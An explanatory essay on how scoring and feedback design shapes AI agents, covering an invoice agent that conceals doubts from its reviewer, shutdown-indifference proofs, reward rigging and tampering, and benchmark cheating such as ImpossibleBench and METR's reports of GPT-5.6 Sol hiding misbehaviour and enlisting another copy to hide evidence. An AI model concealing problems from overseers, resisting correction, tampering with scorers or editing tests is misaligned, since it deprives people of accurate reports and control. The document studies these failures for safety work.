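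In December 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the reports in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), and it adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. Its reason was that the old reports included too many routine events. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department accepts the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and are less closely connected to safety than other measures. The complaint about Cruise's missing takeovers concerned events that companies didn't report, so the change isn't evidence that the regulator had concluded companies were gaming the figures.

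The department says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the regulator could read the rule so broadly, it is easy to see why companies counted differently.

Companies must now report four main kinds of data, besides crashes:

- **System failures.** These are faults that prevent the software from driving reliably. In tests with a driver, companies report each takeover in response to one.
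- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely.
- **Hard braking.** A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
- **Miles driven.** Companies report these monthly, so that others can calculate rates.

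According to the Assembly's paper, all of these except hard braking apply to commercial service as well as testing. The new rules therefore cover far more driving than the old ones.

Takeovers still count if the driver was responding to a system failure. This excludes the courtesy takeovers that Vogt complained about, but someone at the company must decide why the driver took over. And if a driver lets a faulty truck carry on, as Starsky's did, the company has no takeover to report.

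Deciding what counts as an immobilisation also takes judgment. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected to the word "active" in a draft of the definition because companies could interpret it to suit themselves. It also warned that a car might wait half an hour for remote help without the company counting it as unable to continue. The word "active" remains in the definition in the Assembly's paper. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Many of those stops might not count under the new definition, since the cars eventually finished their trips. A similar question about what to count arose eight years earlier with Cruise's car behind the taco truck.

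Hard braking is less open to interpretation because sensors can measure it. But SFMTA points out that a sudden stop may be an excellent response to a surprise or the result of driving too fast beforehand. Almost no streets in San Francisco have a high enough speed limit for the rule to apply, though more self-driving has taken place there than anywhere else in the state.

SFMTA also suggested using information from the emergency services to check whether companies' immobilisation reports were complete. Police officers and firefighters often have to deal with the stopped cars and have no reason to make a company's record look better.

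## Does leaving feedback out of the score remove the reason to manipulate people?

California's new rules leave routine takeovers out of the public record. A company that uses AI agents could go further and exclude every human reaction from the agents' rewards and reputation scores.

The main argument for leaving feedback out is that training strengthens any behavior that raises the score. If no rating or override can move the score, an agent gains nothing by flattering, misleading or avoiding the people who give them. The experiments on manipulation support this. The therapy chatbot had a reason to look for gullible users only because their ratings were its reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, the models misled people far less often.

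Leaving feedback out of the score should also make the feedback more honest. Starsky's safety driver let the truck make mistakes without taking over because he thought takeovers hurt the company. A reviewer who knows that an override won't lower the agent's score has no such reason to hold back.

A score that leaves out human feedback omits whatever people notice and automatic measures miss. Agents may also still have a reason to manipulate people, because people can affect the work being scored even if their verdicts don't count toward the score.

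### The invoice agent without the penalty

If the company drops the 3-point penalty for each override and counts only completed payments, the gain from concealing doubts falls from 23 points to 5. The remaining 5 points come from payments that the open agent had no time to make because it was flagging doubtful invoices.

Leaving feedback out of the score weakens the pressure to conceal doubts but doesn't reverse it. How much it helps depends on how strongly training optimises the score (β in the earlier calculation about flattery). Suppose the agent conceals its doubts on 10% of days before training. With β = 0.1, a 23-point advantage for concealment raises this to 53%, while a 5-point advantage raises it to only 15%. With β = 1, even a 5-point advantage raises it to 94%.

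Leaving feedback out of the score also removes a reason to improve. Under the penalty, the concealing agent could gain 6 points by learning to pay every invoice correctly. Under a payments-only score, it already has 100, so learning to do this would not raise its score.

So far, an override has corrected the payment, which still goes out and counts toward the score. If an override cancelled the payment instead, the open agent would lose 8 payments and the concealing agent would lose 2. The reviewer's decisions would then affect the score even though the company had left them out of the formula.

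| Score | Open agent | Concealing agent | Gain from concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, minus 3 per override | 71 | 94 | 23 |
| Payments only | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Payments only, if overrides cancel payments | 87 | 98 | 11 |

The company could try to close the gap by awarding points for flags. The open agent's ten flags result in five fewer payments, so half a point per flag would make the two agents equal at 100. At 0.6 points per flag, the open agent would be ahead, 101 to 100. But a bonus large enough to put it ahead would also reward pointless flags. If every flag reduced the number of payments by half a payment, an agent that flagged all 100 invoices would make 50 payments and score 50 + 60 = 110.

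### Paying the agent as if nobody had stopped it

Another remedy is to compensate the agent for the payments that the reviewer cancelled. This is a simple case of *indifference*, a design in which an agent expects the same total reward whether or not someone overrides it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses a version based on a proposal by its co-author Stuart Armstrong.

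In this model, the agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets its normal reward if nobody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down properly if somebody does. The agent can gain by preventing the press if the shutdown reward is too low, or by causing one if it is too high, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. No fixed shutdown reward stays right for long, because the normal reward the agent can expect changes as it works.

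Soares and colleagues therefore add a compensating term to the shutdown reward. It depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[normal reward | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a].

Suppose an agent expects 100 points from a day's work if nobody stops it, and 10 for shutting down properly. There is a 50% chance that its supervisor will stop it. Reassuring the supervisor would cut that chance to 10%, but the effort would reduce the points from its work to 99. Without compensation, the agent expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 points if it leaves the supervisor alone and 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10 = 90.1 if it reassures them, so it does better by reassuring them.

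With compensation, the agent gets an extra 100 − 10 = 90 if the supervisor stops it, so leaving the supervisor alone is worth 100 whether or not it is stopped. If it reassures the supervisor first, the compensation is 99 − 10 = 89 and it gets 99 either way, so it now does better by leaving the supervisor alone. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any value, however small, merely to change the probability of being stopped. In the parcel example, compensation would raise the average value of the corridor from 5 to 10, so the agent would have no reason to take the detour and disable the stop.

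The amount has to reflect what the agent would have earned without the shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder rule, which sets the amount to what the agent expects to earn once it reaches the point where people can shut it down. An agent whose prospects have already worsened by then may still gain by avoiding that point.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to a robot that changes jobs during an evening. At the door of a concert, it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Half of the visitors are old enough, and judging by looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses a point each time it asks for identification and each time a human catches a wrong wristband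 decision, but humans check only 1% of visitors.

The robot earns about 0.50 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, so it learns to give them to everybody and sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction when the robot moves to the bar, which cancels whatever it expects to earn there. Only the penalties then affect its choice at the door. It loses 1/300 of a point per visitor if it judges by looks and 1/200 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it judges by looks. At the bar, it still serves the people with wristbands.

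A weakness of the correction is that the robot would, on average, neither gain nor lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount to make the correction more stable.

Soares and colleagues object to the simpler approach of penalising manipulation. They argue that the agent would still benefit from changing people's beliefs, so the penalty would only reward it for finding methods that the designers' definition of manipulation had missed. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

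### Why an indifferent agent lets the off switch break

Compensation removes both the agent's reason to disable an override and its reason to keep the override working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra work.

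Suppose that work reduces the agent's normal reward from 100 to 99. If somebody presses the button, a safe halt is worth 10 and machines that keep running are worth −1,000.

| | Machines that halt | Machines that keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reward, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown reward, if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, if somebody presses | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

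The compensation covers the disaster in full, so the agent skips the extra work. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so even if the work were tiny and the harm enormous. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will.

Flagging doubtful invoices is a similar kind of extra work, because it helps the reviewer decide what to override. If the company credits the agent for cancelled payments, the open agent's score returns from 87 to 95 and the concealing agent's from 98 to 100, so the gap is 5 again. If the company also makes up for the time spent on flagging, the agent scores 100 whether it reveals its doubts or conceals them, so it has no reason to prefer either.

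Compensation can also reward an agent for getting itself stopped. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it averages 5 points. But it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is based on 10 points, and the agent expects 10 however the coin lands. An invoice agent with the same kind of reward could gain by provoking its supervisor into stopping it on days when it would otherwise score badly.

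Soares and colleagues think that a different way of calculating what would have happened otherwise might solve the coin problem. They consider the agent's neglect of the off switch harder to fix, because the agent neglects the switch for the same reason that it doesn't resist being stopped.

A designer could instead rank the agent's goals, so that no amount of ordinary work could make up for a broken override. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

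These proofs are about idealised agents that calculate the best action, whereas a language model learns habits from training. They are still relevant because they show which behaviour earns the most reward, and training tends to push a model towards that behaviour.

### When the agent can choose its teacher

A company that excludes feedback from the score still needs a way to tell the agent what people want. It might let reviewers' comments change the agent's goals without rewarding or penalising it for them. But learning goals differs from learning facts, because the agent already has values, and these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process (Armstrong, 2015, *Motivated Value Selection*).

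*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. A successful banker gets a reward of 10 and a successful doctor gets 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, suppose one reviewer of an invoice agent insists on a phone call for every change of bank details and another accepts an email. If the agent follows the rule of whichever reviewer it asks, it could make more payments by asking the lenient one.

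Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this to different degrees. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process then gives to a reward function R. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's experience is only evidence about those facts. Formally, for some fixed probabilities P(R | world),

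P(R | h) = the sum, over all possible worlds, of P(R | world) × P(world | h).

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it expects to learn. Taking the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each, must give the same result for every policy:

E[R | policy 1] = E[R | policy 2].

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. If the parents always agree, asking one of them only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of each career goal whichever parent it asks. But the child can still influence the process, because when the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides the goal.

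Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still does better by asking her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor if it asks the father. Yet asking her is worse under both the banker's reward and the doctor's. Under the banker's reward, asking the mother gives 9 and asking the father gives 10. Under the doctor's reward, asking the mother gives 0 and asking the father gives 1.

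Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. Under any riggable process, some relabelling of the possible reward functions would lead the agent to do it.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as White or Black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Whether or not it does this, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a White win and a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent changes the rule, it can earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

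They also trained agents in a small simulated world with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without asking, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it estimated that taking the money was worth 4.9, but by the parents' standard it was worth −0.1. An invoice agent could similarly learn not to ask a question if the answer was likely to be no.

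To fix this, they propose basing the goal on what people would have said if the agent had followed some harmless default policy. They compare it to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what the person would have written.

In the experiments, agents with goals of this kind behaved properly. But to use them, a company would have to predict reliably what people would have said. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A company that wants to correct its agent's goals after deployment therefore has to accept some risk of rigging.

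### Agents that protect or ignore their scoring rule

Some agents could also interfere directly with the scoring rule, or with the updates that people make to it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several designs in a simulated world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly counts rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles.

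| Design | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Makes both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both |
| Judges future results by its current reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges future results by its current reward function and ignores possible changes | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
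| Tries to learn what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent resists correction because it expects that it would stop collecting rocks once corrected. The third agent plans as if its goals would never change, so it has no reason to prevent a correction. It resembles Q-learning, which ignored the supervisor's interruptions in the parcel example.

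These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for reputation scores. For the second and third designs, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. If other people or agents can see the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A published reputation score affects the world because clients use it to decide whom to hire. An agent that ignores future changes to its score may therefore still have a reason to influence the score now.

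The fourth design seems best in the example because the agent seeks out the user instead of just tolerating correction. But its designers must specify in advance how people's feedback relates to what those people want. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent with a strong reason to learn people's preferences might interrogate them forcefully.

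### Ignoring rewards that come from changing people

An agent can get an override by doing poor work, or avoid one by misleading the reviewer. Leaving overrides out of the score removes both effects. A more selective method would keep the effect of the work and remove the effect of misleading the reviewer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to do this.

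The designers first identify a *delicate* part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate influence can easily harm. In training, they then reward an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, they simulate the future but set the delicate part to the values it would have had after some default action.

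In the simplest test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the rewards as if the person always stayed on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, so it still responds to what has happened.

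In the invoice example, the delicate part could be what the reviewer believes about each invoice. Suppose the company keeps its penalty of 3 points per override, but calculates it as if the agent had flagged every doubtful invoice. With those flags, the reviewer would have overridden 8 payments under either agent, so the open agent scores 95 − 24 = 71 and the concealing agent scores 100 − 24 = 76.

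The gain from concealing is 5 points, the same as under exclusion, but the agent still has a strong reason to improve. If the concealing agent learned to pay every invoice correctly, it could raise its score from 76 to 100, a gain of 24 points. The same improvement would raise its score by 6 points under the ordinary penalty and not at all under exclusion.

It is hard to find out what the reviewer would have done. If the agent conceals its doubts, the company doesn't know which invoices the agent should have flagged. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't generally reveal effects of this kind over several steps, though a simulation can. The company could calculate the penalty for test invoices with known errors, but for real invoices it would need a good model of its reviewers.

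### Harm without a reason to cause it

Leaving feedback out of the score, or using a path-specific objective, can remove an agent's reason to influence people, but the agent may still influence them as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of the difference between intended outcomes and side effects. In this account, an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if that outcome helps to bring about something the agent values.

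The 5 points left in the invoice example could lead to such a side effect. An agent scored on payments alone might write shorter explanations because they take less time. The reviewer would then know less about each invoice and miss more errors, as if the agent had set out to mislead them.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a news service, recommendations had the side effect of making users more interested in the topics they were shown. Recommendation systems trained in the ordinary way gradually changed users' interests, which made their clicks easier to predict. Path-specific objectives slowed this change without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing users the same topics.

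Their method therefore protects people only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it rarely does harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. A busy reviewer's attention is probably less stable, because any agent that sends more work or explains less will affect it.

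### Selection can bring the signal back

A company can exclude overrides from training and still use them to decide which agents to keep. Suppose it runs 20 invoice agents, of which 10 are open about their doubts and 10 conceal them. Every month it retires the 4 agents with the most overrides and replaces them with copies of agents with the fewest. The open agents get 8 overrides a day and the concealing agents get 2, so the company retires 4 open agents in the first month and 4 in the second. In the third month it retires the last 2, along with 2 concealing agents. All 20 agents now conceal their doubts, although overrides never affected any agent's reward.

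In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection has this kind of effect. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve an agent's results but the agent's training method doesn't lead it to learn that behaviour. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. When it cooperated, it lost half a point in the current round and gained one point in the next. An agent that always cooperated would average 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for one that never did. The training method counted only the current round's points, so the agent should have learned not to cooperate.

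Agents trained this way almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes settings such as the speed of learning. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Ordinary training gave them no reason to do so, but selection favored the agents that did. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a higher score when selection takes place.

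Cooperation was harmless in this test, but selection could equally favour an agent that wins a reviewer's trust now and gets fewer overrides later. The hidden incentive also affected behaviour without selection. In three of five runs that Krueger and colleagues show, Q-learning learned to cooperate because the algorithm didn't separate the effects of the agent's current choice from those of its past habits.

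Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with 20 recommendation systems and selected the most accurate ones every ten steps. Selection made the systems accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only among systems that were more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate systems, users' interests changed less with selection than without it. This suggests that the problem may grow as agents become more capable. However, the researchers built the influence on users into their simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in real services.

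One countermeasure, Krueger and colleagues' *context swapping*, puts each agent into a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of any changes it has made. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in most versions of the test, but it didn't work in the simulated news service. Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping slowed the change in users' interests at first but led to more change later, because the systems eventually became more accurate.

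A company could rotate its reviewers in the same way, so an agent couldn't benefit for long from one reviewer's misplaced trust. But rotation wouldn't help with the invoice agents, because concealing a doubt reduces overrides that same day.

Choosing among versions of an agent usually shapes its behavior much less than training does. Picking the best of 16 versions gives developers at most the information in four yes-or-no answers, while training can use millions of ratings. Developers are unlikely to select a trick that works only on a few gullible users unless one of the versions has already learned it. A general habit such as flagging fewer invoices is much easier to select for, because it affects every day's record.

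Developers can't avoid selection by ignoring the feedback, because they record it to find and fix faults. But they can look at more than the number of overrides. An engineer who read the records would see that the open agent had flagged all 8 of its payments that the reviewer stopped, and that the concealing agent had presented both of its stopped payments as routine.

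## How do agents game scores based only on performance?

A company that keeps human reactions out of both training and selection still has to score its agents on some measure of performance, such as payments made or tests passed. Agents can game these measures without influencing anybody. When the score is a training reward, researchers usually call this *reward hacking*.

### When is a score safe to optimise?

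Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a score could make an agent's work worse. They compare the *true reward*, which measures what the designers want, with a *proxy reward*, which is the score the agent actually gets. Let J(A) be the average total reward of an agent that follows policy A. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

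J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

In other words, switching from A to B raises the score but makes the work worse. A score that counts the invoice agent's payments is hackable in this sense. The concealing agent makes 100 payments and the open agent makes 95, but the concealing agent's work is worth 64 and the open agent's is worth 95.

A score can leave something out and still be safe from gaming. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot can never gain points by doing less cleaning overall. If the score counts only the attic, the robot can gain points this way, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 point while cleaning both other rooms earns nothing.

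A score that ignores differences in value can also reward less valuable work more. Suppose the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but each room earns 1 point. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns 2 points for work worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point for work worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same score would be safe, because any two rooms would be worth more than any one.

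Even the safe cases become unsafe if the robot can act at random. For example, suppose all three rooms are worth 1 and the score counts only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic, every other day, averages 0.5 points for work worth 0.5, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 for work worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every score can be hacked. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, the only exceptions are scores that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and scores that are useless because they are the same for every policy.

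The simplest version of the proof uses an agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start to decide which policy to follow. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree about which policy is best and which is worst. Suppose also that a third policy has the same true reward as an agent that follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst one otherwise, but the same proxy reward as an agent that follows the best policy 80% of the time. An agent that follows the best policy 70% of the time then gets a higher true reward than the third policy but a lower proxy reward. Such cases are impossible only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

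The result still holds even when only high-scoring policies are considered, or when the agent must be almost predictable. But if designers can restrict the agent to a finite list of policies, there is always at least one safe score that differs from the true reward and still rates some policies above others.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A score counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never find them. For example, a dishwashing robot's score would give it no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards for several simulated tasks. Optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is therefore a reason for designers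 not to assume that a score is safe, but it can't be used to predict how much harm to expect.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy, so an agent that games its score a little but still does better than the base policy isn't reward hacking.

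### Narrowing the task, passing the test and tampering with the scorer

An agent can raise its completion rate by dropping work it hasn't finished. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a simulated task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete, and it can remove orders from the report. An agent that has correctly processed three of six orders scores 50%, but it can raise its score to 100% by removing the other three.

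Adding work can have the same effect. An agent that has finished two of its four orders can add two easy ones that nobody asked for and complete them. It has then completed four of its six orders, and its score rises from 50% to 67%. The self-driving companies that chose easy roads raised their miles per disengagement in a similar way.

An agent can also pass tests without doing what the user asked. A program's tests check only some examples of what it should do, so an agent can write code that recognises those examples and returns the expected answers. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a language model in 147 different environments, lists lookup tables, constant answers and leaked reference solutions among the reward hacks found.

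Agents can also interfere with whatever computes the score. Zhong and colleagues mention an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 model altered the function that measured time, so that the scorer recorded the wrong speed for its program. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

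These attempts to understand scorers can affect systems outside the test. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

These routes can overlap. An agent that edits a test file, for example, both satisfies the test and changes the scorer. Skalse and colleagues point out that, in principle, a reward could penalise every form of tampering, so that tampering would no longer benefit the agent. But the designers would have to anticipate every form, and somebody would have to detect it.

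### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It is hard to measure how often agents cheat, because a passing score usually looks the same whether or not the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this by creating programming tasks that nobody could pass honestly. It started with two standard collections of tasks: LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has real faults in large software projects.

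A language model then changed the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. In a *one-off* change, it altered a single expected answer, such as requiring 3 where the correct answer was 2. In a *conflicting* change, it kept the correct test and added a second test that required a different answer. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests. An agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

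The SWE-bench set includes only tasks where both the original correct solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. The agents could read and edit the tests and had several chances to submit.

GPT-5, the strongest coding model in the experiment, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Stronger models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

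Claude models mostly edited the tests despite being told not to. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. In one case, a test required the same value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any string, and both checks passed. Other programs counted the test's calls to them and changed their answer on the second call.

Small changes to the setup had large effects. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. In another version, the agent could end the task by asking a person to step in.

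| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Looser → strictest instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% |
| Looser → strict instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% → 54% |
| No exit → option to ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% → 9% |

The option to ask for human help also reduced o3's cheating from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little. An invoice agent that loses payments whenever it flags a doubt has an incentive not to flag doubts.

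Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored most of the honest performance, though they could still write code that recognised particular tests. Averaged over all the models, feedback after each failed submission raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

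These rates come from tasks where honest work can't succeed, so they don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary jobs. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Kezendirane cites a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which 13 leading models did longer tasks with more natural shortcuts and took the shortcuts between 0% and 13.9% of the time. But ImpossibleBench is good evidence that an instruction not to cheat may fail when a test rewards cheating, especially on complicated tasks.

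### One model with three time horizons

METR encountered the same problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

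The estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

A model's success rate depends on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if METR discards the four tasks. The 30% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the four honestly, and the 70% figure is too high if it couldn't have solved them all. Discarding the four tasks avoids choosing between these assumptions but leaves less evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no data on several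 of the most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI capabilities. If an operator used time horizons to decide how much work an agent could do unsupervised, the highest estimate would be more than twenty times the lowest.

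METR adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also learn worse behavior. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models in simple environments where they could game the score, according to Zhong and colleagues. The models then gamed their scores in new ways in more complex environments. Some edited both their own reward function and the code that trained them, which raised their reward and helped them avoid detection. The researchers had chosen environments that were easy to game, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

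OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. But it warns that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in later models could mean that they have learned to avoid detection.

### When the test itself is wrong

A score can be misleading even when the agent hasn't cheated, because tests sometimes reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each one.

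For the new audit, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

OpenAI classified 35.5% of the audited tasks as having tests that were too narrow. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a working solution with a different name would fail. OpenAI also classified 18.8% as having tests that were too wide, such as a set that covered three separate faults when the instructions described only one.

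The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass them without luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which left little room for honest improvement.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the instructions left out.

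Faulty tests and remembered answers can change which agent looks better. Suppose a client compares two agents on 100 tasks, 16 of them faulty. The first agent solves 90% of the 84 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, for a score of about 76. The second solves 80% of the sound tasks but remembers the answers to 12 of the faulty ones, for a score of about 79. The second agent ranks higher even though it is the weaker programmer, and it does so without breaking any rules or tampering with the scorer.

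OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks.

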